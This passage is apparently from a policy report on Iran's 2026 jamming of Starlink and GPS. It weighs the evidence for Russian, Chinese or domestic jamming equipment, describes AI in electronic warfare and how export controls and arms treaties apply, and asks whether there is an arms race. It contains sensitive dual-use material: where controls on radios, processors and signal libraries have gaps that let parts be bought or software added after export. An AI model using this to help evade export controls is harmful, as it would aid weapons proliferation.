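Gharib's analysis concluded that someone was spoofing GPS rather than jamming it, because the terminal detected plenty of satellites but did not use their signals, whereas a jammed terminal would detect few or none. This reasoning is sound if the terminal rejected GPS automatically. But users can also set a Starlink terminal to ignore GPS, and Iranian activists were circulating advice on how to keep terminals working, so the setting alone doesn't prove spoofing.

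Data from gpsjam.org, cited by The Washington Times (2026), offers some support, showing more GPS interference around large Iranian cities after the blackout began. Iran had also been a source of false GPS signals for more than two years. From August 2023, airline pilots near the Iranian border reported that fake signals were taking over their navigation systems. Researchers then used satellite data to trace one spoofer to Tehran, according to the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *GPS spoofing affecting civil aviation* (2024).

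Many news reports put the loss of Starlink data at 80%. Militarnyi's *Persian Tales of a Thousand and One Starlinks* traced this figure to Amir Rashidi of the Miaan Group, a digital rights organisation. Rashidi got it from anonymous users and said it applied to "some areas" of Iran. Reza Pahlavi, the exiled crown prince, also gave a figure of 80%, but for the share of contacts on Starlink who had been cut off.

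Other estimates are lower. Desmarais reports in *Iran could be blocking Starlink during internet blackout* that Filter.Watch, an Iranian internet rights group, found losses of up to 40% in parts of Tehran and suspected mobile jammers. At that level, short messages get through but video calls do not. NasNet, a group of Iranian Starlink activists, said losses in Tehran fell from about 35% to 10% after it worked with Starlink's engineers.

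Aceto and colleagues conclude that losses reached 80% in some areas at times, with less or no disruption elsewhere. This fits jammers that cover a neighbourhood and then move elsewhere. But nobody has published data from a representative sample of terminals, and SpaceX, which could provide it, made no public comment. Militarnyi's writer argues that the disruption was never nationwide. He knows the subject well, but he has worked with SpaceX against Russian jamming and openly admires the company.

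### Russian, Chinese or domestic equipment

The case that the equipment was Iranian is strongest for the false GPS signals, since someone in Tehran was already transmitting them in 2023. Nobody has shown who built that transmitter, but pilots had been reporting such signals for years, so Iran did not need a new foreign system to send them in January 2026.

Rashidi believed that the government was doing something "beyond GPS jamming", but it is less clear where the equipment for that came from. Alp Toker, the director of the monitoring group NetBlocks, told Desmarais that the pattern closely resembled Russian jamming of satellite terminals in Ukraine, and suggested that Russia might have shared its techniques. Lamson and Notte provide stronger evidence. They report that by mid-2024 Russia was helping Iran upgrade its electronic warfare, including GPS jamming, and had shared lessons from Ukraine.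 They use "reportedly" for the transfer of particular systems, but not for these claims. The evidence that Russia shared know-how is therefore fairly good, though it does not show that Russians took part in the January operation.

The evidence for Russian hardware is weak, and it changes with the system named:

- **Kalinka.** UNN's *Iran may have used Russia's Kalinka system to jam Starlink* describes it as a jammer, while Harici, a Turkish outlet, describes it as a device that detects Starlink terminals from 15 km away. A detector would help the police to find terminals, but it would not cause packet loss.
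- **Murmansk-BN.** Lamson and Notte write that Russia "reportedly" installed these long-range jammers around Iran. Desmarais traces the reports to an Israeli television channel and a Telegram channel. The Murmansk-BN works on shortwave, far below Starlink's frequencies, so it could not have caused the losses even if Iran has it.
- **Volna Kupol Garant.** Russia built this jammer specifically against Starlink, at a cost of about $15 million. According to United24 Media, Russian forces first tried to suppress Starlink in 2024, Ukrainian troops quickly neutralised the equipment, and no wide deployment followed until 2026. Russia seems unlikely to have had one to spare for Iran that January.

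The argument that Iran used Chinese jammers rests mostly on resemblance. O'Neil (2026), in *Digital Iron Curtain*, argues that the jammers resemble Chinese systems and were too sophisticated and expensive to have been developed in Iran, although she does not identify any device. China's help with Iranian internet censorship is better documented, but equipment that filters traffic on a cable cannot jam a satellite link.

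The most likely explanation is that Iran combined its own spoofing with mobile jammers of unknown make, and Russian advice helped. A captured jammer or a clear photograph of one could easily change this assessment.

### The reported Krasukha sightings

The Krasukha-4 is a large, truck-mounted Russian system designed to jam airborne radars. Armada International's *Cobra Shows its Fangs* gives its frequencies as 8 to 18 GHz, which many satellite links also use, and its advertised range as 300 km. A confirmed transfer to Iran would be the clearest case of a finished high-power system spreading from one state to another.

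The most specific claim comes from the Institute for the Study of War, an American research organisation. It wrote in September 2025 that satellite images from January 2024 showed a Krasukha-4 at Bandar Abbas, a port on the Strait of Hormuz. It cited *Iran-Russia Defense Cooperation* (Notte and Lamson, 2024), a study for the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. But Desmarais quotes a study from the same centre, apparently this one, as saying that there is "no hard evidence" that Iran received the system, although it is "not inconceivable". The institute also reported that an outlet run by Iran's military had just discussed acquiring the Krasukha-4, which could mean either that Iran had none or that it wanted more.

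Iran's Cobra-V8 jammer, unveiled in 2023, could explain the difference between these accounts. Its roof antennas are very similar to the Russian system's, so a satellite image of one could easily be mistaken for an image of the other. Armada International could not establish whether Iran had bought the Russian system or was making it under licence, and reverse engineering is also possible. Neither government has confirmed any Russian help.

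Armada International also estimates how weak the jamming would be at full range, but this calculation is unreliable. It uses an antenna gain of 96.5 decibels for a dish about one metre across, while the standard formula gives about 37 decibels, which is nearly a million times lower.

Other claims add little evidence. Defence Security Asia's *Confirmed* reports a sighting but leaves open whether Russia had delivered the system or only brought it for an exercise. The Space Review's *The Iranian use of space operations during Epic Fury* calls it "highly likely" that Iran has integrated the Krasukha-4 and the Murmansk-BN. Its footnote for that claim cites a 2022 article about Russia's own capabilities, which cannot be evidence of a later transfer.

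In *How Far Can Russian Arms Help Iran?*, Smagin (2026) says the Russian military flights that landed in Iran early in 2026 may have carried EW systems, but he calls this "mostly speculation". He adds that most Russian weapons in Iran, including sniper rifles that neither government had announced, became known through photographs and videos. A Krasukha is much harder to hide than a rifle, so the lack of an undisputed picture of one counts somewhat against the claim.

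The Cobra-V8 certainly exists and probably draws on Russian technology, but no delivery of Krasukhas has been proven. Russian EW equipment could also reach Iran through combat aircraft. United24 Media's *Leaked files suggest Russia negotiated Su-57 jet sales with Iran and Algeria* describes a price table, supposedly from a Russian state company, that includes about €588 million of EW and avionics packages for 48 Su-35 fighters. Analysts have linked the order to Iran. The documents are unverified, and a listed price does not show that anything was delivered.

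### Jamming in the war that began on 28 February 2026

When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, Iran expanded its jamming to satellite navigation and Starlink across the region. The Space Review reports that interference had affected the navigation of about 1,100 ships near the Strait of Hormuz by the end of April. It puts the disruption of Starlink at up to 80%, the same figure as in January, but doesn't explain how it was measured. Iran shut down its internet again on 1 March, this time for 86 days (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026, *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran*). The shutdown made it even harder for users inside the country to report what was happening to their terminals.

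A US military video from the first weeks of the war appears to show an American strike destroying a Cobra-V8 at a missile site near Bandar Imam Khomeini, according to Defence Blog's *U.S. airstrike destroys Russian-designed EW system in Iran*. Amateur analysts had located several of the vehicles there before the war. Powerful jammers are generally vulnerable to such strikes because they are large and reveal their position whenever they transmit.

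Russia's help to Iran during the war seems to have involved drones more than jammers. Recorded Future's *AI Has Enhanced Iran's Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* (2026), a July analysis by an American threat intelligence company, collects several press reports of this help. According to one, Russia offered Iran fibre-optic drones, drones with Starlink terminals, and training in their use. According to another, it supplied parts for modified Shaheds to improve their communication, navigation and targeting. If these reports are right, Russia was passing on ways to defeat jamming that it had developed or encountered in Ukraine.

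### Whether the transfers involved AI

None of the documented transfers includes a jammer that learns. Recorded Future examined Iran's use of AI in cyber attacks, propaganda, military operations and domestic surveillance, and found that in 2026 AI had very likely accelerated existing capabilities rather than created new ones. The clearest effect was on propaganda. The company did not identify any use of AI for jamming, although Iranian state media had promoted AI in drones, missiles and boats before the war.

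The nearest case of AI hardware comes from Ukraine. In June 2025, Ukrainian military intelligence found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small commercial computer for running neural networks, connected to a thermal camera inside an upgraded Shahed that Russia had fired. Together, they could recognise a target and steer the drone towards it without GPS. Russia may have sent such drones to Iran, but between 28 February and 1 June 2026, no published examination of a downed Iranian drone identified AI components. Few such examinations are public, so some Iranian drones may still have used AI, but the published examinations do not support claims that AI was important in the attacks.

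NtechLab, a Russian company, licensed its FindFace facial recognition system to an Iranian start-up in 2019. Two years later, a firm headed by a member of the Revolutionary Guards took over and distributed licences to companies that supplied the Guards, the defence ministry and the intelligence ministry. Recorded Future bases this account on a journalistic investigation that used leaked company records. FindFace is unrelated to electronic warfare, but software that classifies radio signals could be transferred in the same way, with no shipment for customs officers to inspect.

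Neither the January disruption of Starlink nor Russia's jamming of Excalibur shells required AI. If NasNet's figures are right, the defending side had the more adaptive software. SpaceX's engineers reduced the losses within days by changing how the terminals and the network behaved.

### What spreads easily and what does not

Code is the easiest part of an AI-enabled system to spread. A state that wants a program for classifying signals can start with software published by researchers, such as White and colleagues. Copying it costs almost nothing, and governments cannot use export controls to recall it afterwards.

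Commercial processors are nearly as easy to transfer. They are small, manufacturers sell them in large numbers for civilian use, and a buyer who loses one supplier can often find another, as Russia did for the Shahed's antenna. Test instruments are harder to obtain. Each costs as much as a car, but The Insider's investigation shows that a few hundred a year can still reach a country under heavy sanctions.

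Signal recordings spread much less easily, even though they are only files. Somebody has to collect them near the enemy's equipment, and a government that shares them reveals what it can intercept. Recordings can also become outdated as soon as the enemy changes its software. Russia has surely recorded many Western signals in Ukraine, but evidence that it gave Iran lessons and training does not establish that it also handed over recordings.

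High-power hardware also spreads slowly. It requires specialised amplifiers and antennas, it is expensive, satellites can photograph it, and owners have to maintain it. After Israel damaged Iranian EW equipment in June 2025, Iran's president reportedly asked Belarus for help restoring it, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update, September 8, 2025* (2025).

Trained crews may be the hardest part to transfer. Russian officers can explain what worked in Ukraine, but Iranian crews still have to recognise the same situation under different conditions. Much of the appeal of cognitive EW is that AI could reduce the need for trained crews by making some of the decisions itself, but the evidence so far is discouraging. Recorded Future describes a hacking campaign, apparently aligned with Iran, whose operators used AI to write malware quickly. The security firm that analysed the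 campaign found that AI could not make up for the operators' lack of deep technical understanding. Jamming differs from writing malware, but an inexperienced EW crew would face a similar problem when its software chose a plausible response that did not work.

These differences suggest that AI-enabled jammers will spread first for use against civilian signals. Anyone with a software-defined radio can record a commercial drone's control link or a Wi-Fi network, so a state can train a classifier on those recordings without an ally's help. Iran would need similar recordings of an American fighter's radar to train a classifier on it, and it cannot buy those from a trader in Hong Kong.

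## What export controls and international agreements cover

An export control requires a company to get a government licence before it sends certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. The main control lists have no entry for AI-enabled jammers, so an exporter has to classify the finished jammer by what it does and classify each of its parts separately. The results range from an arms licence for the jammer to no licence for the research behind its software.

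Many governments take most of the entries on their export control lists from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states founded in 1996 to agree on common lists. Its *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) names 42 members, including the United States, most of Europe, India, Ukraine and Russia. China, Iran and Israel are not members. The arrangement is not a treaty, and each government decides which sales to license.

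The Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022) contains two lists, one for munitions and a longer one for dual-use goods. In the United States, the State Department runs the US Munitions List, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Export Administration Regulations, which cover dual-use goods and less sensitive military ones. The EU dual-use list, in the European Commission's *List of Dual-Use Items* (2025), binds every member state directly, while national governments license arms exports themselves.

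### The finished jammer

Entry ML11 of the Wassenaar munitions list covers electronic equipment specially designed for military use. A note to the entry lists jamming equipment, defined as equipment that puts "extraneous or erroneous signals" into radar or radio receivers or otherwise hinders them. This definition covers spoofing as well as jamming. The entry applies whether or not the software learns, so a cognitive jammer and a simple noise generator need the same licence if both are specially designed for military use.

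A separate paragraph of ML11 covers satellite navigation jammers, whether or not they were designed for military use. Read literally, it includes the small plug-in devices that some drivers use to block their employers' trackers.

Category XI of the US Munitions List is similar. An older version, reproduced in Deltek's *US Munitions List Category XI*, covered countermeasures and radios designed to interfere with other transmissions. The current version is more detailed and also covers equipment that searches for and identifies enemy signals. It includes digital radio frequency memories, the circuits in which deception jammers store radar pulses, if they handle more than 400 MHz of spectrum at once with a resolution of at least 4 bits.

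Some civilian jammers fall under the dual-use lists instead. One entry covers mobile phone jammers that imitate a base station or exploit details of the phone network's protocol. It does not cover cruder jammers that only fill the phone bands with noise, so these are less likely to need an export licence.

These rules cover finished military jammers well, but they bind only exporters in states that apply them. A Russian company that wants to sell a jammer to Iran needs permission from Moscow. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a yearbook chapter from a Swedish peace research institute, reports that the UN's arms embargo on Iran came back into force in 2025. The embargo does not clearly prohibit such a sale, because its list of heavy arms includes combat aircraft, warships and missiles, with their spare parts, but has no category for jammers. It would therefore cover an electronic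 warfare package for a fighter more clearly than a jammer on a truck. Russia also rejects the embargo's return as invalid.

### Radio hardware

A commercial software-defined radio is usually not designed for military use, so its classification depends on its measured performance. For example, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/1749* (2020), an earlier edition of the EU list, requires a licence for scanning receivers that have more than 1,000 channels, switch between them in less than a millisecond, scan the spectrum automatically, and identify the signals they receive or the type of transmitter.

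All four conditions must hold, and the last depends mostly on software. A manufacturer can leave out the identification program, and the customer can install a free one later. The finished receiver would then do what the entry describes, though neither the radio nor the program needed a licence under that entry.

High transmitting power is harder to add afterwards. Between 8.5 and 16 GHz, where many airborne radars work, the dual-use lists cover wideband amplifier chips that deliver more than 5 watts. A jammer that produces kilowatts needs many such chips or a large vacuum tube, and the lists cover powerful tubes too. These controls seem well chosen, because high-power hardware is also one of the slowest parts of a jammer to spread.

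The newest EU list loosened controls on one component, the analogue-to-digital converter, which turns a radio wave into numbers that software can process. According to the National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026), converters with 8 or 9 bits of resolution no longer need a licence merely because they take more than 1.3 billion samples a second. At that rate, a receiver can capture up to 650 MHz of spectrum at once, more than ten times the band that SINCGARS radios use. But an 8-bit converter has trouble picking out a faint signal next to a very strong one, which limits its value under heavy jamming.

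Governments also have end-use controls, which can apply to any item, listed or not. In the EU, an exporter needs a licence for an unlisted dual-use product if the authorities say, or the exporter already knows, that it is meant for military use in a country under an arms embargo. The United States has similar rules for China, Russia and several other states. These controls are the main legal barrier to selling ordinary radios for military jammers, but they depend on the exporter or the authorities knowing who the real customer is. The trading companies that supplied Russia with test instruments existed largely to hide that information.

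### Processors

Exporters of field-programmable gate arrays need a licence under the dual-use lists if a chip has more than 700 digital connections or can send at least 500 gigabits a second through its fast serial links. Investigators found a Kintex-7 chip in the Shahed's jam-resistant antenna. Chips in that family fall below both limits, with at most 500 connections and a one-way rate of about 400 gigabits a second. Separate sanctions ban their sale to Russia, but buyers in many other countries could order them like any other industrial part.

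For AI processors, regulators use a score called total processing performance (TPP). In simplified form,

TPP = operations per second, in trillions × length of each number in bits

Nvidia's H100, a chip for data centres, performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of about 15,800. The EU list covers chips with a TPP of at least 6,000. Since 20 November 2026 it has also covered data-centre chips with a TPP between 1,600 and 6,000 if their performance per square millimetre is high enough.

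The Jetson Orin, the small Nvidia computer that Ukrainian intelligence found in an upgraded Shahed, scores far lower. Nvidia advertises up to 275 trillion operations a second for the fastest version, but that figure relies on a shortcut that TPP excludes. Without it, the computer's TPP is about 1,100. A jammer that classifies signals on board needs a computer roughly like this one rather than an H100, so the controls on advanced AI chips mostly do not apply to its processor.

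### Trained models and recorded signals

A trained model consists of a program and its weights, the numbers adjusted during training. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to control weights directly by adding an entry for advanced models whose developers keep the weights private, with a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that BIS never enforced the wider AI Diffusion Rule, which included this entry, and removed the entry in November 2026.

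The entry would have had no effect on jammers anyway. The signal classifier of Joly and colleagues has 4.9 million weights. Training it would take about 10¹⁹ operations, one ten-millionth of the threshold, even if training used every weight once for each of the 1,024 samples in an example, with six operations per use, and went through three million examples a hundred times.

The munitions lists are more useful here because they cover software specially designed for listed military equipment. Wassenaar entry ML21 also covers software that enables ordinary equipment to perform a listed item's military functions. A program that turns a commercial radio into a military jammer fits this description, even if the radio itself needs no licence.

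Whether software is controlled therefore depends more on its purpose than on its design. A network that separates 24 common types of modulation is a research tool. If an engineer retrains the same network on recordings of an S-300's radar and installs it in an aircraft's jammer, it becomes military software. The two files might be the same size and contain nearly identical code, and the engineer can send either one abroad in a few seconds.

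The UK government's *UK Strategic Export Control List* (2025) shows how older definitions apply to such files. It defines "technology" to include algorithms, models and source code, but an entry that covers only "required" technology applies just to the portion "peculiarly responsible" for the controlled performance. A general training method would probably not qualify, but the detailed settings that make one jammer effective against one radar might.

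The closest legal term for training signals is "library". The UK list defines a library as a collection of technical information, "reference to which may enhance the performance" of a system, and the Wassenaar munitions list covers libraries for use with military equipment. A threat library clearly fits. Raw recordings are a less certain fit, because a program refers to them during training and the jammer may never carry them, but the definition is broad enough to include them. According to the National Law Review, the EU's November 2026 update added a separate entry for libraries that help equipment stop roadside bombs by radio, so regulators have begun to treat signal data as a product to control in its own right. Secrecy laws, though, restrict recordings of enemy radars much more than export licensing does.

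### Published research and open software

The technology controls in the Wassenaar lists and the EU dual-use list do not apply to basic scientific research or to information "in the public domain", which anyone may pass on without restriction. The dual-use lists also exempt public-domain software. US dual-use rules exclude published, unclassified technology and software, such as material posted on an open website or presented at a public conference. They also exclude the results of fundamental research, which scientists intend to publish and for which they have accepted no secrecy conditions.

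These exemptions cover most of the simulation research on learning jammers. White and colleagues could release two million pulse recordings, and Joly and colleagues their classifier, without checking where readers lived. The exemptions also let countries learn from each other's research. An American radar engineer can read how researchers at China's National University of Defense Technology fooled neural networks with altered jamming signals, and use the paper to test American classifiers.

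Publishing a description of a jammer does not exempt the jammer itself from export controls, and the exemption for published research does not cover advice that an engineer gives privately to a foreign army. US munitions rules are stricter than the dual-use rules. A defence contractor cannot avoid them by posting controlled technical data online, because it needs authorisation to release the data.

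Ending the exemption would probably achieve little, even though it leaves out the learning algorithm that makes a jammer "AI-enabled", which is usually published. The standard methods are already on thousands of computers, and many of the researchers work in countries that would not apply the new rule. A state that has the algorithm would also need recordings of enemy signals, which are the harder part of the system.

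### Consensus and Russia's veto

Wassenaar members change the lists only by consensus, so a single government can block an addition. SIPRI reports that a Russian veto stopped several additions, and that a growing number of states then adopted the controls on their own. The EU responded by adding controls on items including quantum technology, equipment for making and testing semiconductors, and advanced computing chips, according to a European Parliament research briefing cited in WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025).

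The EU had a particular problem because it normally changes its list only to match international commitments. Member states got around this by making commitments to each other in May 2025 and April 2026, and the European Commission put the agreed items in a new series of EU-only entries. The United States began restricting advanced AI chips in October 2022, about three years before the first of these entries took effect. Russia's veto explains only part of that delay, since European governments also had to agree that they wanted the controls.

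Wassenaar members still agree on less contentious changes. In December 2025 they reported updates to controls on lasers, cameras, parachutes and ceramic composites, and removed controls on certain temperature sensors and underwater lights. None of these changes concerned AI or jamming. The relaxed rule for fast converters almost certainly came through Wassenaar too, which would mean Russia did not object. The need for consensus evidently makes it easier to loosen controls than to add them, at least while Russia is at war with a country that many other members arm.

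The veto has affected export controls on jammers less than those on chips, because finished jammers were on the control lists long before 2022 and the reported disputes concern computing and semiconductors.

### The US rule on remote access to chips

Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy advanced American AI chips appeared able to rent time on them in data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). These four countries rose in the ranking of importers of the chips as US restrictions tightened in the early 2020s.

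The US Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence for advanced chips bound for a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The limit is a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch estimate that this equals about 750 H100s.

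BIS adds together the capacity of connected data centres, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading work across them. The rule also applies to chips already installed. If a data centre in Malaysia later starts serving a Chinese customer above the limit, its owner needs a licence, and data centres that were already doing so have 90 days to get one. Systems that only recommend products or content are exempt. BIS reviews licence applications case by case.

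BIS gives military reasons for the rule, including the danger that advanced AI will help rivals develop better conventional weapons. But the limit is irrelevant to a jammer's own software, since one H100 running at a third of its top speed could perform the 10¹⁹ operations of the earlier example in a little over four hours. The rule is more likely to affect electronic warfare indirectly. Engineers on both sides in Ukraine spend months rewriting jamming and anti-jamming software, and an army whose programmers have better AI models may do this faster.

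The rule's legal basis is uncertain. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity was not subject to its regulations, because the provider shipped nothing to the user. BIS also supported a bill that would give it power over remote access, but Congress has not passed the bill. Commentary in the National Law Review is openly sceptical of BIS's claim that an existing rule has prohibited much of this business since 2023.

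### Do the controls slow rivals?

The rental business is evidence that the controls had some effect. Chinese companies would have had little reason to rent American chips abroad if they could have bought equally good ones at home. Russia's purchases of test instruments through Hong Kong shell companies also suggest that controls had some effect, because each extra trader adds cost, delay and the risk of fraud.

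The same cases show that export controls have gaps. For about three years, a restriction on shipping chips to China did not stop Chinese developers from using them. Quartz (2026) reported that Chinese AI companies may also have bought Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. Each time, American officials responded with clarifications or new rules, but companies had months or years to use the gap first.

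American policy has also been inconsistent. In January 2026, BIS stopped refusing licences by default for chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China and began reviewing applications case by case, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Sellers must meet conditions on outside testing and on checking who uses the chips. Ten months later, BIS restricted remote access to chips of the same class. The two policies are compatible, since both let officials see and approve the customer, but together they make it hard to tell how much Washington wants to slow China down.

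Critics also argue that controls speed up the development of domestic substitutes. When a Chinese data centre cannot buy Nvidia's chips, a Chinese chipmaker gains a customer it might not have won in open competition. China's government had already made self-sufficiency in semiconductors a goal in its *Made in China 2025* plan of 2015. American controls may well have accelerated work towards that goal, but nobody can observe what Chinese companies would have bought and built without them.

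For jammers, the best example of substitution is the Beijing-made chip that replaced the Kintex-7 in the Shahed's antenna. H100s and the best spectrum analysers are much harder to replace. Controls can therefore probably delay a state's largest AI models and its most precise radio engineering, but they are unlikely to keep a small machine-learning program out of a jammer.

### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

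Export controls govern what crosses a border, but they don't limit how an army uses a jammer it has built or bought. The main international talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons with excessive or indiscriminate effects. It has 128 states parties, which decide by consensus, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

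On 21 November 2026, after more than ten years of discussion, these states agreed to start developing an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. A group of government experts has two years to write it. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference settled on the word "develop" because some delegations rejected "negotiate" in the mandate. The experts will also recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the path to binding rules was "still open", according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), while the International Committee of the Red Cross called the result a missed opportunity.

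On 29 October, 163 states voted in a committee of the UN General Assembly for a resolution supporting negotiations. Fakti.bg's *UN begins debate on “killer robots”* lists the five that voted against it: the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea. China and Iran abstained. So none of the states that lead in military electronic warfare research has committed to a ban, though China and Iran have left themselves more room to join one by abstaining.

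Whether the new rules would cover a cognitive jammer depends on how they define autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) describes them as systems that select and engage targets based on sensor data rather than human input. A cognitive jammer selects a radar from sensor data and transmits at it with no human choosing the response. If "engage" includes jamming, as it often does in military usage, the jammer fits this description. Fakti.bg reports that the UN describes autonomous weapons as systems that identify, select and "strike" targets. That wording would probably exclude the jammer, since few people would call a jamming signal a strike.

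The word "lethal" in the talks' title also suggests that they do not cover jammers. The law of armed conflict supports the same reading, because it defines an "attack" as an act of violence against the adversary. Lawyers generally do not count ordinary jamming as violence, because the receiver works again once the jamming stops. Electronic interference could count as violence if the violent result was foreseeable, for example if software chose to send false positions to an armed drone above a city and the drone crashed into a residential building.

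The future instrument is much more likely to cover systems that join a jammer to a missile. The Growler carries both, and if its software found a radar, determined that jamming was not enough and launched a missile without the crew's approval, it would be selecting and striking a target. The Red Cross also wants to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can predict. A jammer that learns during a mission is unpredictable by design, but such a ban would cover it only if governments agreed to call it a weapon.

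### The US-China statement on nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also agreed on the need to develop military AI prudently. It was the first such joint statement by the two countries' leaders. It is a political declaration with no definitions, inspections or penalties, and a later government can drop it without breaking any treaty.

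The statement does not cover autonomous jammers, because they do not decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. They could still interfere with the radars and satellite links that inform the people who do. A president could keep full control of the final decision but have to make it without information that the other side's jammer had blocked.

### Radio law and military jamming

The oldest relevant rules come from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinates radio frequency use. Nearly every state is a member. Article 45 of its constitution requires radio stations, "whatever their purpose", to avoid harmful interference with other members' services. The ITU's Radio Regulations, a separate treaty, also forbid false or misleading signals, which, read literally, rules out spoofing.

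But under Article 48, states keep "their entire freedom" over military radio installations. It also requires these installations to follow, "so far as possible", the rules on preventing harmful interference and helping in an emergency. Governments disagree about how much this requirement limits their freedom. A navy could argue that a jammer cannot avoid interference because interference is its purpose. That argument is much weaker when the navy unintentionally jams an airliner or a neutral ship, since better aim or less power might have prevented this.

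Enforcement of international radio rules is weak because the ITU's Radio Regulations Board can examine complaints, publish its findings and ask a government to stop, but cannot impose fines. In 2024 it asked Russia to end interference with satellites that served several European countries. It had also found, after a complaint from Iran, that providing Starlink service from Iranian territory without permission broke the rules. Iran could therefore cite radio law when it acted against Starlink terminals in January 2026, although that law gave it no right to disrupt satellite navigation in neighbouring countries.

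Unlike the Geneva definitions, the ITU's rules do not depend on whether a jammer is a weapon or who chooses its targets. A state is responsible for its transmitters whether an operator or an algorithm picks the frequency, so the rules cover a self-directed jammer to the same extent as any other military radio. An operator can learn which frequencies to leave alone, but a program rewarded only for disruption may learn to jam an emergency channel because it is the easiest to block. American forces already keep lists of frequencies that their own jammers must avoid, including international distress channels. Engineers could build such a list into a learning jammer as a limit that training cannot change, but no international agreement currently requires this.

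## Procurement and spending data: is this an arms race?

None of these rules limits how many jammers a state may buy for its own forces. If the major powers are building up their electronic warfare in response to each other, their budgets and contracts should reflect it. The United States publishes much of this information, but China publishes far less, so researchers have to infer its priorities from thousands of small procurement notices.

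### What counts as an arms race

Scholars of international relations mostly use the term "arms race" more narrowly than politicians and journalists, who apply it to almost any military competition. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), by Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, takes its definition from a 1979 article by Michael Wallace. Under this definition, the military spending of two or more states grows abnormally fast at the same time because of the military rivalry between them rather than domestic politics. The states must also have roughly comparable capabilities, and their foreign and defence policies must depend heavily on each other.

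Wallace put normal growth in defence spending at 4 to 5% a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at more than 10%, sometimes reaching 20 or 25%. Over ten years, a $100 billion budget would grow to about $155 billion at 4.5% a year, $259 billion at 10% and $619 billion at 20%. The usual examples of arms races are the naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War and the nuclear race between the United States and the Soviet Union. Other scholars use different thresholds or none.

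Calling something an arms race in this sense requires evidence that each side is reacting to the other, that spending is growing abnormally fast, and that the money buys arms. A lot of AI spending does not meet the last condition.

States can make each other less secure without an arms race, and without either wanting a war. In 1978 Robert Jervis described the security dilemma, in which many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. Suppose a country fits its aircraft with jammers that can handle unfamiliar radars, to protect its pilots. Its neighbour sees that those jammers could also blind the neighbour's air defences at the start of an invasion, so it buys better radars and more missiles. Both countries have now spent a great deal, and the pilots are in as much danger as before.

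Charles Glaser, who later revisited Jervis's idea, pointed out that making a rival less secure is not obviously bad, since it may deter an attack. It becomes a problem when the rival responds, and governments may misjudge how much of a response they need. Software makes that judgment harder. Scharre said in an October 2025 podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez that a state can count its rival's aircraft and tanks but has no good way to tell whose swarming algorithm is better. Jammers are also hard to compare, because a satellite can photograph the truck that carries one but not the software inside, and a cautious government may assume the worst.

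### Why Scharre rejects the term

Scharre accepts that the United States and China arguably have comparable capabilities and interdependent policies, but he objects to calling their AI competition an arms race. He argues that AI is a general-purpose technology similar to electricity, not a weapon, and expects its larger long-term benefits to come from civilian uses. He also argues that military spending on AI is too small to count as an arms race. Bloomberg Government estimated that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7% of a budget of more than $700 billion. Private companies invested much more, but mostly not in weapons.

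AI made up only 0.7% of the Pentagon's budget that year, so it could not have been driving an arms race in overall spending. Even if the Pentagon had doubled its AI spending, its whole budget would have grown by only 0.7%. But Wallace's test concerns growth, and a single year's share does not show how fast military AI spending was rising.

Scharre still thinks the competition is dangerous. If one side automates its decisions to react faster, the other may feel forced to do the same, until the fighting moves too quickly for commanders to control or stop. He compares this to high-frequency trading, where algorithms have contributed to sudden market crashes. Regulators can halt trading when prices move too fast, but nobody has that power over two armies. Scharre allows that such a contest would be an arms race in the looser sense that biologists use, in which predators and prey keep adapting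 to each other. This sense also fits jammers and radios fairly well, since the designers of each keep adapting to the other.

He also worries that armed forces will cut testing short if they believe they are in a race. His example is the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Under schedule pressure, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. That condition later caused a crash that killed 19 people in April 2000. The programme manager blamed a funding deadline, so the case shows that rushed testing can be deadly, but not that competition with a foreign rival causes the rush.

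Scharre still held the same view of spending in the 2025 interview. According to the published summary, AI makes up roughly 1% of the US defence budget, and the contest between the United States and China is an "adoption competition". He thinks working out how to use the technology matters more than getting it first. Electronic warfare offers some support for this view, since a military that updated its threat libraries much faster than the US Air Force does could overtake one with better algorithms.

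### Officials who speak of a race

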